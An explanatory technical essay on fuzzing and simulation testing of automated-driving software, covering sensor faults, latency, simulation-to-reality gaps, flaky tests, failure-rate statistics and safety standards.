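The comparison with a clean run excludes scenarios in which Apollo would have failed anyway. FusED's replay with ideal fusion serves the same purpose. FADE counts crashes as violations, but also blocking other road users, speeding, running a red light and not reaching the destination.

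The table gives some of the average numbers of violations, with 100 scenarios per fault and ten repeats.

| Fault | Camera | Lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor points in the wrong direction | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Sensor has shifted position | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |
| Rain | 10.2 | 85.8 (rain and snow together) |
| Snow | 22.6 | |
| Broken lens | 34.2 | |
| Mist on the lens | 0.2 | |
| Lost laser beams | | 60.8 |

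Apollo compensated almost completely for a misaligned camera but hardly ever for a misaligned lidar. According to Tian, Ding and colleagues, Apollo gets positions and distances mainly from the lidar and uses the camera mostly to classify objects, which explains the difference. If a lidar points 2 degrees too far to one side, a car 30 m ahead appears about 1 m out of place, which can be enough to make it appear to be in the wrong lane.

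Testing the camera network on images from a misaligned camera could have shown large position errors, and engineers might have spent weeks fixing a problem that barely affected the driving. But testing it on labelled images of traffic lights with a red or yellow tint would have revealed a fault that did affect the driving. When the white balance shifted towards red, Apollo mistook green lights for red and stopped, and when it shifted towards yellow, Apollo mistook yellow lights for green and drove through. The lidar couldn't correct these mistakes because it doesn't measure colour.

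Redundancy also fails when one cause affects both sensors. Strong light can overexpose the camera and saturate the lidar at the same time, and Tian, Ding and colleagues found considerably more violations when it did. Tests that degraded only one sensor at a time would have made Apollo look safer than it was.

Some of their explanations go beyond the data. They conclude that Apollo tolerates an ageing lidar fairly well, perhaps by gradually relying more on other sensors. But short simulated drives can't show adaptation over years, and Apollo showed little tolerance, with 51 to 61 violations in 100 scenarios. They also describe snow and ice on the lens as similarly severe obstructions, although ice caused only 2.7 violations and snow caused 22.6.

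The search found more violations than random sampling did with the same scenarios and the same number of fault settings. Tian, Ding and colleagues also recreated some violations with a real car running Apollo 6.0, using cardboard boxes in place of other road users. On average, the car failed in 60% of the selected cases with a partly covered lens and 92% of those with strong light on both sensors.

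The ranking of faults probably won't carry over to driver assistance, where many systems have no lidar. In openpilot 0.8.5, steering depended on the camera alone, so no second sensor could correct for a camera pointing in the wrong direction. The software itself would have had to detect the misalignment and compensate for it.

### Right answers that come too late

A network can also give the right answer too late. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s can first detect a stopped car from 45 m away. Braking at 6 m/s² takes 33.3 m, which leaves 11.7 m, or 0.58 seconds, for the system to process the image and apply the brakes. If perception normally takes 0.1 seconds but takes 0.7 seconds in heavy traffic because it has more objects to process, the car crashes even though every detection is correct.

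Delays also affect steering. Imagine that a car is y metres off centre and that the software moves it back at a speed proportional to y, but uses a measurement that is τ seconds old:

rate of change of y at time t = −k · y(t − τ)

Without a delay, the car returns smoothly to the centre. If k·τ is greater than about 0.37, it overshoots and weaves, and above about 1.57, each swing is wider than the last. With k at 2 per second, weaving starts at a delay of 0.18 seconds and the swings begin to widen at 0.79 seconds. Real steering is more complicated, but the principle is the same.

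An ordinary accuracy test gives a network the same score whether it takes 50 milliseconds or a second. Timing the network by itself doesn't capture how long its output waits for other modules, or the slowdown when several programs share a processor.

System-level fuzzing can reveal failures caused by late messages, but DriveFuzz and FusED mostly prevent these failures by keeping the driving software synchronised with the simulator. If either tool finds no failures, that is therefore only weak evidence that the software handles late messages safely.

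A better test would keep the clocks synchronised and add delays deliberately. The tester could delay the camera's output by 0.1 seconds, then 0.2, and so on, and compare each run with the original, as FADE does for sensor faults. This would show the delay at which the car first fails in that scenario, which engineers could compare with the delays they measure on the real hardware.

### Searching for failures of one module

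*MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for failures caused by one chosen module. It attributes a failed run to a module only if that module, and no other, made an error during the run. It uses separate checks to identify errors in perception, prediction, planning and control.

They first applied this definition to two existing fuzzers, AV-Fuzzer and BehAVExplor. Each ran for six hours in CARLA on Pylot, an open-source modular driving system.

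| Modules in error | AV-Fuzzer | BehAVExplor |
|---|---|---|
| Perception only | 9 | 6 |
| Prediction only | 17 | 57 |
| Planning only | 23 | 9 |
| Control only | 2 | 3 |
| None or several | 47 | 190 |

Nearly half of the failures that AV-Fuzzer found in Pylot, and 72% of those that BehAVExplor found, had no single module as their cause. Among the rest, BehAVExplor's results suggest that prediction is the weak point, while AV-Fuzzer's point to planning. A count of failures by module, like the one for DriveFuzz, therefore partly reflects how the fuzzer searches.

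Wang and colleagues also measured how often an error in one module causes the whole system to fail. For prediction errors, the average was 1% with an error threshold of 0.1 m and 45% with a threshold of 1 m. For perception errors, it rose from 3% at the lowest threshold to 19% at the highest. Most of the perception errors that a module-level test would report at these thresholds did not cause the system to fail.

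MoDitector's fitness function rewards errors in the chosen module and penalises errors in the others. Over four starting scenarios, MoDitector found 55 failures due to perception alone, 75 due to prediction, 72 due to planning and 14 due to control. The best of the three other methods (random generation, AV-Fuzzer and BehAVExplor) found 18, 25, 34 and 7 respectively. The comparison favours MoDitector because it searches for the failures that the researchers count, while AV-Fuzzer and BehAVExplor look for any dangerous situation. The additional failures are still useful to a developer who wants to improve one module.

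The strict definition selects failures that are easier to repair, but it excludes some interesting ones. Autoware's crash over the kerb involved both control and perception, so MoDitector would discard it. A conflict between two functions might not qualify either if each module behaves correctly by its own standard.

The definition also does not prove what caused a crash. A small perception error may occur early in a run and have nothing to do with a crash ten seconds later. To check, a tester could replace the suspect module's output with correct values and rerun the scenario, as FusED does for fusion.

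### What the developers said

A developer's confirmation is valuable because researchers usually decide for themselves what counts as a bug. Kim, Liu and colleagues reported all 34 of their bugs, including the known one. By the time they published in 2022, developers had confirmed ten, eight in Autoware and two in CARLA, and were working on patches. The 13 in Behavior Agent were awaiting confirmation. The confirmed share of 29% is a minimum, because unanswered reports may also be correct.

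Kim, Han and colleagues report no confirmation from Baidu of the faults they found in Apollo. Their patches for four of the 15 causes are good evidence that they had located those faults, but the patches don't show whether the original behaviour was a mistake or deliberate. For example, Apollo forbids lane changes near junctions, which left it stuck behind a stopped vehicle. The ban could be a sensible precaution, but Apollo's documentation also describes the car finding a new route after a long wait, and Kim, Han and colleagues found that the planner had no such function.

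## Whether a simulated failure would happen on the road

Nearly all the crashes described so far happened in simulators, so a developer may repair a fault that would never cause a failure on a road. The difference between a system's behaviour in a simulator and on a road is called the simulation-to-reality gap. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that this gap can mislead testers through false alarms, which are failures that occur only in the simulator, and false confidence, which arises when the simulator is less demanding than the road and hides a real failure.

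### Four things a simulator can get wrong

A simulator approximates camera images, radar and lidar readings, the car's movement and other people's behaviour. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) separately measured how simulated images, depth readings and movement differ from real ones. They drove a small Donkey Car with a camera and a lidar-like depth sensor around indoor tracks, recorded its exact position with motion-capture cameras, and compared the car with a simulated copy.

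The simulated images looked quite unlike the real ones, scoring 0.21 to 0.23 on a structural similarity scale where identical images score 1. A version of DAVE-2 trained only on real images drove a course with one obstacle on a bend and another just after it. It finished all five real runs but left the road in all five simulated ones. In another room, with a background it had never seen, it failed all three real runs but passed all three simulated ones, probably because the simulator left out the unfamiliar details that caused the real failures. The mismatch between simulated and real images therefore produced false alarms and also hid real failures.

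This casts some doubt on the crashes found in openpilot. The camera network made an error in all four crashes that Zhong and colleagues traced, and its images came from CARLA. On a real image of the cyclist, its confidence might have been well above 13.5%. The rule that discarded the radar reading was part of openpilot's code, but the simulations can't show how often a real camera would trigger it.

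Simulated depth readings were wrong by 11 cm on average and by about a metre at worst. A modular system that relied on this sensor to find obstacles failed four of eight real runs on the course with the bend, but none of eight simulated ones. When the researchers gave its planner the true obstacle positions, all eight real runs succeeded, so the failures came from perception. Radar has had less attention, although it is common in driver assistance. Of the 235 studies in their 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues found 56 on camera perception alone, 23 on lidar and 10 on radar.

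To compare how the simulated and real cars moved, the researchers sent both the same recorded commands. The simulated car turned in a circle with a radius of 0.98 m in either direction, while the real one needed 1.14 m to the right and 1.79 m to the left. When braking, the simulated car stopped 2 cm shorter than the real car's 18 cm. It had approached a third more slowly, so it must have braked less hard, and the two errors partly cancelled out. On this small, slow car, these differences affected the driving less than perception did. A full-size car at motorway speed, with its weight shifting on its suspension, might give a different result.

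The obstacles in this experiment stood still, so it did not measure how the behaviour of other road users affects the outcome. That effect can be large. Suppose the ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² from 20 m/s, with another car 15 m behind it at the same speed. If the driver behind brakes equally hard after half a second, the gap shrinks by 10 m, leaving 5 m. If the driver takes a full second, the gap would have to be at least 20 m to prevent a collision, so the cars collide.

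Fifty of the 235 studies concern making simulated traffic realistic, for example by adjusting it until it matches recordings, and 12 concern pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. But a fuzzer searches for rare behaviour, so traffic that is realistic on average isn't enough. The tester needs to know whether a person would ever make the particular manoeuvre the fuzzer found, and a recording of ordinary traffic may not contain it.

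### A miniature car and its copy

*Mind the Gap!* compares failures in much more detail, though only for lane keeping. Stocco and colleagues used a Donkey Car one sixteenth the size of a real car on a track 11 m long and 52 cm wide. They built the simulated track from a photograph of the real one, and matched the virtual camera's height, field of view and frame rate to the real camera's. They trained each of three steering networks, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, twice, once on 30 simulated laps and once on 30 real laps. All six resulting networks could drive 50 laps without leaving the track.

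On these undisturbed laps, the distributions of steering angles in the two environments were statistically indistinguishable, but the distributions of the cars' positions on the track differed. Comparing only the steering angles would therefore have made the simulator seem more faithful than it was. The real car followed a more jagged path with more corrections, possibly because of noisier images and a delay between each command and the wheels' response.

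Stocco and colleagues then damaged the camera images during the drive, using 19 effects, each at five strengths. Testing every combination on the three networks took 285 laps in each environment.

| Damage to the image | Laps in each environment | Stayed on the simulated track | Stayed on the real track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
| Weather effects | 60 | 4 | 7 |
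| Brightness, contrast or saturation | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Reduced resolution | 45 | 30 | 35 |
| All | 285 | 88 | 79 |

They conclude that such failures are more frequent in the real world, but the totals, 206 against 197, are close. The failures differed more in severity. In 191 laps the real car left the track and could not return, compared with 152 laps for the simulated car. The simulator also underestimated the harm from some effects and overestimated it from others. Changes in brightness, contrast or saturation were much more harmful on the real track, while reduced resolution was slightly less harmful there.

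The severity score, which also depends on where the car left the track, was the same in both environments for 58% of the tests, worse on the real track for 27%, and worse in the simulator for 15%. Comparing only success and failure is more useful to someone with a list of simulated failures. Stocco and colleagues list 86 tests that succeeded in simulation (two fewer than in their other table), and 25 of these, or 29%, failed on the real track. By subtraction, only about 18 of the 199 tests that failed in simulation succeeded on the real track. Roughly nine in ten simulated failures therefore also failed there, although 72% of all real laps failed.

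Adversarial attacks gave a different result. In each attack, the researchers calculated one small pattern that would push a network's steering to the left or right, and added it to every image. Chauffeur failed under 8 of 12 attacks in the simulator and none on the real track. Epoch failed under all 12 in the simulator and 10 on the real track, while DAVE-2 failed under all 12 in both. No attack did more harm on the real track than in the simulator, and some did less, probably because real images vary more, which disturbs a pattern that works on clean simulated ones.

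The main weakness of the comparison is that each network had different weights in the two environments, because one copy was trained on simulated images and the other on real ones. The difference in weights, rather than in environment, may explain why some failures did not transfer. Stocco and colleagues could have checked this by training two copies on the same images and counting how often their results differed. In the later indoor experiment, the same network drove in both environments, but it had not been trained on simulated images. The same is true when a car maker tests its finished software in a simulator.

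The researchers also looked for a way to decide which simulated successes deserve a real test. They ran each image through the network many times with random neurons switched off, and used the spread of the answers as a measure of the network's uncertainty. Testing only the 42 successes with high uncertainty would have found 21 of the 25 real failures and avoided 44 real tests. (They put the saving at about 13 hours, but at their stated five minutes per test it would be under four.)

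### Making simulated images look real

If unrealistic images cause false alarms, one remedy is to translate each simulated image into something like a photograph before the driving software receives it. Stocco and colleagues did this with CycleGAN, a generative network that can be trained without matching pairs of simulated and real images. They trained it on 5,361 simulated images and 6,639 real ones.

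CycleGAN contains two generators. G makes simulated images look real and F does the reverse, while two other networks learn to tell the results from genuine images. To stop the generators from producing a convincing picture of some other road, the training also penalises

‖F(G(s)) − s‖ + ‖G(F(r)) − r‖

where s is a simulated image and r a real one. An image translated there and back should return to what it was. This still doesn't guarantee that the road stays in place. If G always moved the lane 10 pixels to the left and F moved it back, the penalty would be zero, but a car steering by G's images would drive off centre.

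Stocco and colleagues checked this indirectly. They trained a network to estimate the car's position on the track from the translated images, which were labelled with its position in the simulator. They then tested the network on 6,638 real images for which they had placed the car by hand. Its average error was 2.3 cm, about 4% of the track's width, so the translation must have kept the lane roughly where it was. The car stood still for these images, on the same track as in training, so the check doesn't cover motion blur or new roads.

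Diffusion models can do the same job. A program adds enough noise to the simulated image to remove its texture but keep its rough layout, and the model then removes the noise in the style of real photographs. The simulator can supply a map of distances or road edges to guide the model. In the 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues counted 179 studies that try to reduce the gap, of which 14 use diffusion models and 12 use generative adversarial networks such as CycleGAN. The adversarial networks mostly alter camera images, while the diffusion models also produce video and traffic.

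Lambertenghi and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that generated images can contain artefacts and invented content, and take time to produce. If a diffusion model needed 0.6 seconds per image, generating the images for a 30-second drive at 20 images per second would take six minutes. A simulator running in lockstep can wait for each image, which a real car can't do.

Many of the usual quality scores measure whether generated images resemble real ones, so a realistic image of the wrong road can still score well. A better check is to run a segmentation network on the original and translated images and compare the areas it labels as road. The threshold for this comparison needs to be chosen carefully. Suppose a road 7 m wide fills 300 pixels in one row of the image and the translation moves it 15 pixels sideways. The overlap is 285 pixels and the combined area is 315, so the intersection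 over union is a seemingly good 0.90, even though the road has moved 35 cm. For lane keeping, the tester should compare the positions of the lane lines directly, and do so over successive images, because a line that jumps back and forth could make the car weave.

### Crashes that don't happen twice

Some simulated failures don't recur even in the simulator. A simulation is flaky if the same scenario can have different outcomes when repeated. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports that repeated tests in CARLA with the same starting conditions and events varied significantly.

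*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists several possible causes in a small robot, including the physics engine, rounding in calculations, the order of events, fluctuations in the neural network's running time and delays between software modules. These can reinforce one another. If a busy processor delays a camera image by a twentieth of a second, the planner may use the previous image. At 20 m/s, the car moves a metre during that delay. It then brakes slightly later, the next image is different, and a near miss can become a crash.

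Estimates of how common this is differ widely. Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, found that a third of their driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially flaky, according to the summary in *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026). The causes included bugs in the simulator and its rendering engine. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports 1% to 5%, depending on the definition of failure. The definition matters because a tiny change can flip the result of a run that ends close to the limit between pass and fail. Zhong and colleagues checked FusED with 200 repeated runs, which all had the same outcome, so careful synchronisation can help a great deal.

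Fuzzers are especially vulnerable to random crashes because they try many scenarios and keep the worst results. If each of 100 scenarios has a 1% chance of a random crash, there is a 63% chance that at least one will crash. The fuzzer then selects that scenario as a parent and uses further runs to test variations of it, even though the crash was random. If developers add the scenario to their automatic tests, they get a flaky test, which according to *SensoDat* (2024) can block a new software version without revealing any bug in it.

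The obvious remedy is to repeat runs, but this takes a lot of time. If a scenario crashes in 80% of runs, a tester needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one run without a crash. At AV-Fuzzer's 3.6 minutes per run, that takes 50 minutes. AV-Fuzzer can do roughly 167 runs in ten hours, so running every scenario ten times would limit it to about 17 different scenarios in that time. Repeating only its 13 violations ten times each would add about eight hours to the 20 hours of searching, but would not reveal scenarios that had passed by luck.

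Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, investigated whether machine learning could identify flaky tests with fewer reruns. This could save time, but testers shouldn't discard every scenario predicted to be flaky. A crash in three runs out of ten may come from a timing fault that also exists in the real car. It is better to report the crash rate and find out whether the variation comes from the simulator or the driving software. Rerunning a test also can't correct an error in the simulated car, such as the wrong brakes, because the error affects every run.

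### Asking a second simulator

A second simulator can reveal some of these errors. In the image-perturbation experiments described earlier, the same damage to the camera image could make DAVE-2 fail often in one simulator and hardly at all in another. Stocco and colleagues also cite work by Borg and colleagues that found low agreement between two simulators but did not compare either one with a real car.

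Several researchers have therefore proposed combining simulators and putting more trust in failures that occur in all of them. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) argues for combining them during the search, because a fuzzer that evaluates each scenario in only one simulator risks producing flaky tests.

Agreement between simulators is stronger evidence that a failure would happen on the road when the simulators make different mistakes. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 scenarios would cause a failure on the road, and that each simulator reproduces 80% of these failures but also shows a failure in 10% of the harmless scenarios.

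| Failures the tester trusts | Real failures | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those in one simulator | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Those in both, with independent errors | 32 | About 10 | 76% |
| Those in both, with the same false alarms | 32 | 95 | 25% |

If the two simulators' errors are independent, requiring them to agree removes most false alarms but also loses eight real failures. If both raise the same false alarms, perhaps because they use the same physics engine, the tester loses those eight failures without removing any false alarms. Lambertenghi and colleagues make the same objection in their review, where they argue that the benefits reported so far don't establish that agreement between simulators means agreement with a real car. A failure that occurs in only one simulator may also be real, if that simulator has the better radar model. It is therefore reasonable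 to examine the failures that both simulators produce first, but not to delete the rest because the simulators disagree.

### From the simulator to the test track

Between a simulation and a public road, testers can replace the simulated parts with real ones step by step. Usage of the names varies, but these are the main steps:

| Test | Real parts | Simulated parts |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware in the loop | A control computer, camera or other device | The car's movement and the traffic |
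| Vehicle in the loop | The moving car | Some or all of its surroundings |
| Mixed reality | The car, its sensors and the actual surroundings | Added obstacles or road users |
| Test track | The car, its sensors and the road | None, though dummies may replace people |

Hardware-in-the-loop testing is useful for suspected timing faults because the driving software runs on the car's own processor. The setup can also include a real camera. In their review, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues cite a study in which Pahk and colleagues made simulated images more realistic, then tested a lane-keeping assistant with real camera hardware.

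The indoor experiment compared the later steps directly. In the vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the real car moved around an empty track while the software received only simulated images or depth readings. In the mixed-reality tests, the software received real sensor data with simulated obstacles added. For the depth sensor, the program compared the real and simulated distances at each pixel and kept the shorter one, so a virtual box hid whatever was behind it.

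| Test on the course with the bend | DAVE-2 failures | Modular system failures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 5 of 5 | 0 of 8 |
| Vehicle in the loop | 5 of 5 | 2 of 8 |
| Mixed reality | 0 of 5 | 4 of 8 |
| Real car and obstacles | 0 of 5 | 4 of 8 |

Putting a real car in the loop did not help DAVE-2, because its problem was the images. Mixed reality matched the real results for both systems, and the modular system hit obstacles in the same place. But four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate between about 16% and 84%, so the exact match is partly luck. The virtual obstacles were also less accurate towards the edges of the picture. With two obstacles 1.6 m away, the real and virtual obstacles overlapped by only 29%.

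Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend using simulation for broad coverage and then replaying the critical cases with a real vehicle. The next test for a fuzzed failure should depend on its suspected cause. A late message should be tested on the real computer, a skid with the real car, and a missed cyclist with a real camera and a dummy cyclist.

Few published studies test whether a failure found by fuzzing also happens in a full-size car. Zhong and colleagues ran FusED's crashes only in the CARLA simulator. Tian, Ding and colleagues, who tested Apollo, recreated some of their sensor-fault violations with a real car. Fremont and colleagues, whose work appears in the 2026 review, specified scenarios in simulation and then ran matching ones with a real vehicle.

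The Apollo cases show that failures found by a search can happen on a real car, but they don't show what share would, because the researchers chose which ones to recreate. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for benchmarks that pair simulated and physical runs and report every combination of pass and fail. To estimate within ten percentage points what share of simulated failures would happen on a real car, researchers would have to stage about 100 randomly chosen ones on a test track.

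## What fuzzing results can support in a safety argument

The developer of a driver-assistance system writes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Fuzzing can give stronger evidence against that argument than for it. One reproducible crash shows that the tested version has a hazard, at least in the simulator, and refutes a claim that the system always copes with that situation. Even a thousand runs without a crash don't show that the system is safe, because the fuzzer may have missed the situations in which it would crash.

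A fruitless search still counts for something if the fuzzer is good at finding faults. Say engineers consider it equally likely that the software does or doesn't have a serious fault in its handling of cut-ins. If the fuzzer would find such a fault 90% of the time, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability of a fault from 50% to 9%:

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.09

A fuzzer that would find the fault only 30% of the time lowers the probability to 41%. Developers can estimate this detection rate by inserting known faults into the software and counting how many the fuzzer finds. The estimate will be too high if the inserted faults are easier to find than real ones, which seems likely when the same people choose the faults and design the search.

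Crashes and clean campaigns are both evidence only about the software version tested. FusED tested openpilot 0.8.5, so neither the crashes it found nor a clean campaign could show whether the current version is safe. After an update, the developer can quickly rerun the scenarios that led to crashes, but finding faults that the update introduced requires a new search.

### Why the share of failing runs is not a failure rate

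The percentage of generated scenarios that end in a collision depends on the fuzzer as much as on the software, because a guided search is designed to generate more of the scenarios that cause trouble. A figure such as 10% therefore doesn't show by itself how dangerous the software is.

Suppose hard cut-ins make up 1% of the situations a car meets in traffic, and half of a fuzzer's runs test them. The system fails in 20% of hard cut-ins and never in anything else. It would then fail in 50% × 20% = 10% of the fuzzer's runs, but in only 1% × 20% = 0.2% of situations in traffic. If 90% of the runs tested hard cut-ins, the same software would fail in 18% of all runs.

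Even the 0.2% failure rate means little without knowing how long each situation lasts and how often situations occur. If each lasts 30 seconds and they follow one another without gaps, the rate is one failure in a little over four hours of driving. If only one 30-second stretch in a hundred contains a situation, it is one failure in over 400 hours.

Comparing two versions of the software by the share of runs that fail is also risky. When a developer repairs the most common failure, the fuzzer shifts to other weaknesses and may report as many failing runs as before. Running both versions on the same list of scenarios avoids this problem, but a list that came from fuzzing the old version favours the new one, as it did when Zhong and colleagues tested a repair.

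### Correcting for the search

Importance sampling is the standard way to turn results from a biased selection into a rate for ordinary traffic. It gives each run a weight, which is the probability of that scenario in traffic divided by its probability in the search:

failure rate ≈ [f(x₁) · p(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + f(xₙ) · p(xₙ)/q(xₙ)] / n

Here n is the number of runs, and f(x) is 1 if the system fails in scenario x and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of x is p(x) in traffic and q(x) in the search. With 1,000 runs, the cut-in example looks like this:

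| Situation | Share of traffic | Share of search | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cut-in | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 100 | 2 |
| Anything else | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 0 | 0 |

Two weighted failures in 1,000 runs give the correct rate of 0.2%. A thousand scenarios drawn at random from traffic would also be right on average, but they would contain only about ten hard cut-ins and two failures, with a 14% chance of no failures. The biased search produces 100 failures, so its estimate is much more precise.

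The formula gives an accurate result only if p is accurate. If hard cut-ins were really 3% of traffic, the true rate would be 0.6%. Recordings of traffic can show how often drivers cut in and at what distance, but a scenario may have dozens of values, and p must be the probability of the whole combination.

It also needs q, which most driving fuzzers don't provide. In a genetic search, the chance of generating a particular scenario depends on which earlier ones did well, which parents the program picked, and how it mutated them. Dividing the runs into "hard cut-ins" and "anything else" afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because a search that looks for small gaps will also concentrate on the hardest cut-ins within the first group. The 20% failure rate for that group would therefore be too high.

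Finally, q must be above zero wherever the system can fail in real traffic. If the search never tries a stationary car at night, weighting its results cannot account for failures in that situation.

A tester can fuzz first and estimate the failure rate afterwards. The fuzzer shows roughly where the failures are. The tester then stops the search, writes down a fixed sampling rule that favours those regions, and draws new, independent scenarios from it. Drawing some of them, say 10%, directly from the traffic model limits each scenario's weight to at most 10, so one unexpected failure in an ordinary situation can't overwhelm the estimate.

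In the cut-in example, one such failure among the 500 ordinary runs would have a weight of 1.98, as much as 99 failures in hard cut-ins, and would nearly double the estimated failure rate. The claim that ordinary driving is safe therefore depends on those 500 runs, none of which failed.

### What a run of successes can prove

If a system fails in a share r of all situations, the probability that it gets through n randomly chosen ones without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the r at which this probability falls to 5%. For large n,

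r ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three, where 3 is the negative natural logarithm of 0.05, rounded. If 500 random, independent scenarios produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 0.6% with 95% confidence. In the cut-in example, ordinary situations make up 99% of traffic, and their failure rate could still be up to 0.6% after the 500 runs without a failure. The overall rate could then be around 0.8%, four times the estimate.

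The rule doesn't apply to 500 runs of a fuzzer, because the runs would have to be drawn from the traffic distribution. A fuzzer generates its scenarios by search, and many are slight variations on a few parents. If 500 scenarios descend from the same four, the tester may have learned little more than from four runs. The software also has to stay the same throughout the runs. A developer who repairs a failure after run 300 and then gets 500 clean runs can count those 500, but not the 299 before the repair.

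Applied to deaths on real roads, the same arithmetic gives enormous numbers. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. People in the United States were dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, so the answer is

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

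without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. If one person died along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. On motorways, where fewer people die per mile, it would be higher still.

A thousand simulators running in real time at 30 mph could cover 275 million miles, or 9.2 million hours of driving, in just over a year. But the result would only put an upper limit on the death rate in the simulated world. Unlike with real driving, the developer would then have to show that the simulated traffic, sensors and car movement are realistic enough for the limit to apply on the road, including in the very rare events that kill people.

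The road record of a driver-assistance system also reflects how well its drivers supervise it. A system that misses one stopped car in a thousand could have an excellent record because attentive drivers kept braking for it, and 275 million clean miles with those drivers would provide little evidence of how safe the same system is with less attentive ones.

### Coverage, and hazards outside the scenario space

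Nobody can drive or simulate enough to rule out rare failures by counting failures alone, so a safety case also has to argue that the tests covered the right conditions. The natural way to judge this is against the operational design domain. Testers divide it into conditions such as road type, speed, light and weather, and record which values and combinations they have tried.

Testing every combination of conditions is rarely possible. Ten conditions with five values each have 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations, and at AV-Fuzzer's 3.6 minutes per run, testing each once would take 67 years. Covering every pair of values from different conditions takes far fewer runs. There are 1,125 such pairs and each run covers 45, so the tester needs at least 25 runs. Some pairs will unavoidably be repeated, which raises the number, but a few dozen well-chosen runs are enough. Those runs would miss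 a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as darkness, high speed and a stationary vehicle, unless one of them happened to combine all three.

Marking a range of conditions as covered also gives little evidence about how the system behaves throughout that range. One of Autoware's collisions occurred only when an obstacle stood within a 66 cm stretch about 15 m from the starting position. A tester who put one at 12 m could have marked "obstacle at 10 to 20 m" as covered without triggering the collision. Coverage tables and fuzzing complement each other because a table shows which ranges are untested, and a fuzzer can search within a range for small areas where the system fails.

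Finding out what the list of conditions leaves out is harder. The 76 values in FusED's scenarios described the sun, the weather and six other vehicles. None described a police car's flashing lights or a traffic cone in the lane, so no number of runs could have tested the system against either. Crash reports, insurance claims and drivers' complaints are useful because they can reveal conditions the tester didn't think of.

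I. J. Good, building on wartime work by Alan Turing, developed a way to estimate how much a list of scenarios is missing. The tester takes a random sample of events from the road, sorts them into types, and counts the types that occurred only once. That count divided by the total number of events estimates the probability that the next event will be of a new type. If 40 types appear once each among 10,000 events, the estimate is about 0.4%. It depends on how finely the tester divides the types, and it covers only events about as frequent as those the sample could catch. But it can at least show that the list is far from complete.

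### What standards and regulations require

ISO 21448, *Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2022), is the standard closest to the purpose of fuzzing. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a neural network failing to recognise a cyclist in a camera image, and hazards from misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee. The standard divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer has to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios, for example by changing the software or restricting where it operates, and argue that unknown hazardous scenarios are rare enough to accept.

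A fuzzer turns unknown hazardous scenarios into known ones. Even one new scenario is useful, so it doesn't matter here that the share of fuzzing runs that fail doesn't estimate how often the system fails on the road. The safety argument must also show that the remaining unknown scenarios are rare, which requires random sampling or road data rather than fuzzing.

| Document | Systems | Role of simulation |
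|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Driver assistance and automated driving | One accepted test method among several; the developer has to justify the models |
| UL 4600 (first edition 2020) | Vehicles that drive without human supervision | Evidence in a safety case, which also has to argue that the simulation is valid for the claim |
| UN Regulation 171 (in force since 2024) | Level 2 assistance | Admissible if the maker shows that the simulation tools are credible; physical tests remain |
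| UN rules for automated driving, drafted for adoption in 2026 | Levels 3 to 5 | Part of a safety case, with a similar credibility check, alongside audits, physical tests and monitoring in use |
| US automatic emergency braking standard (2024) | Emergency braking | None in the official tests, which take place on a track |

UL 4600 doesn't cover driver assistance, but its approach is useful. The developer states a claim, gives the evidence for it, and must address reasons the evidence might be wrong. An independent assessor then examines the argument. The standard doesn't prescribe a number of tests. If the developer reported that the fuzzer found no collisions in 10,000 runs, the assessor would ask how it chose the runs, which failures its oracle could detect, and how anyone knows the simulated radar resembles a real one.

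Regulation 171 applies more directly. A manufacturer that wants to use simulation has to show what its tools can do, how accurately they reproduce real measurements, that the models and data are sound, that the people using them are competent, and that the tools suit the purpose. Accuracy is harder to show for fuzzing because engineers usually check a simulator against test-track recordings of ordinary manoeuvres, while a fuzzer searches for extremes such as a cut-in at three metres. A simulator can pass that check and still be wrong in the scenarios the fuzzer reports. The manufacturer would need to repeat a random sample of the failures on a track and include the comparison with simulation in its evidence.

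In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles, and a regulator gets involved mainly when something seems wrong. The emergency braking rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), sets out track tests with a dummy vehicle and specifies the dummy's dimensions, radar reflectivity, and appearance in visible and near-infrared light. It also includes tests for false activation. Using a physical dummy avoids most doubts about simulated sensors, but track tests can cover only a few situations.

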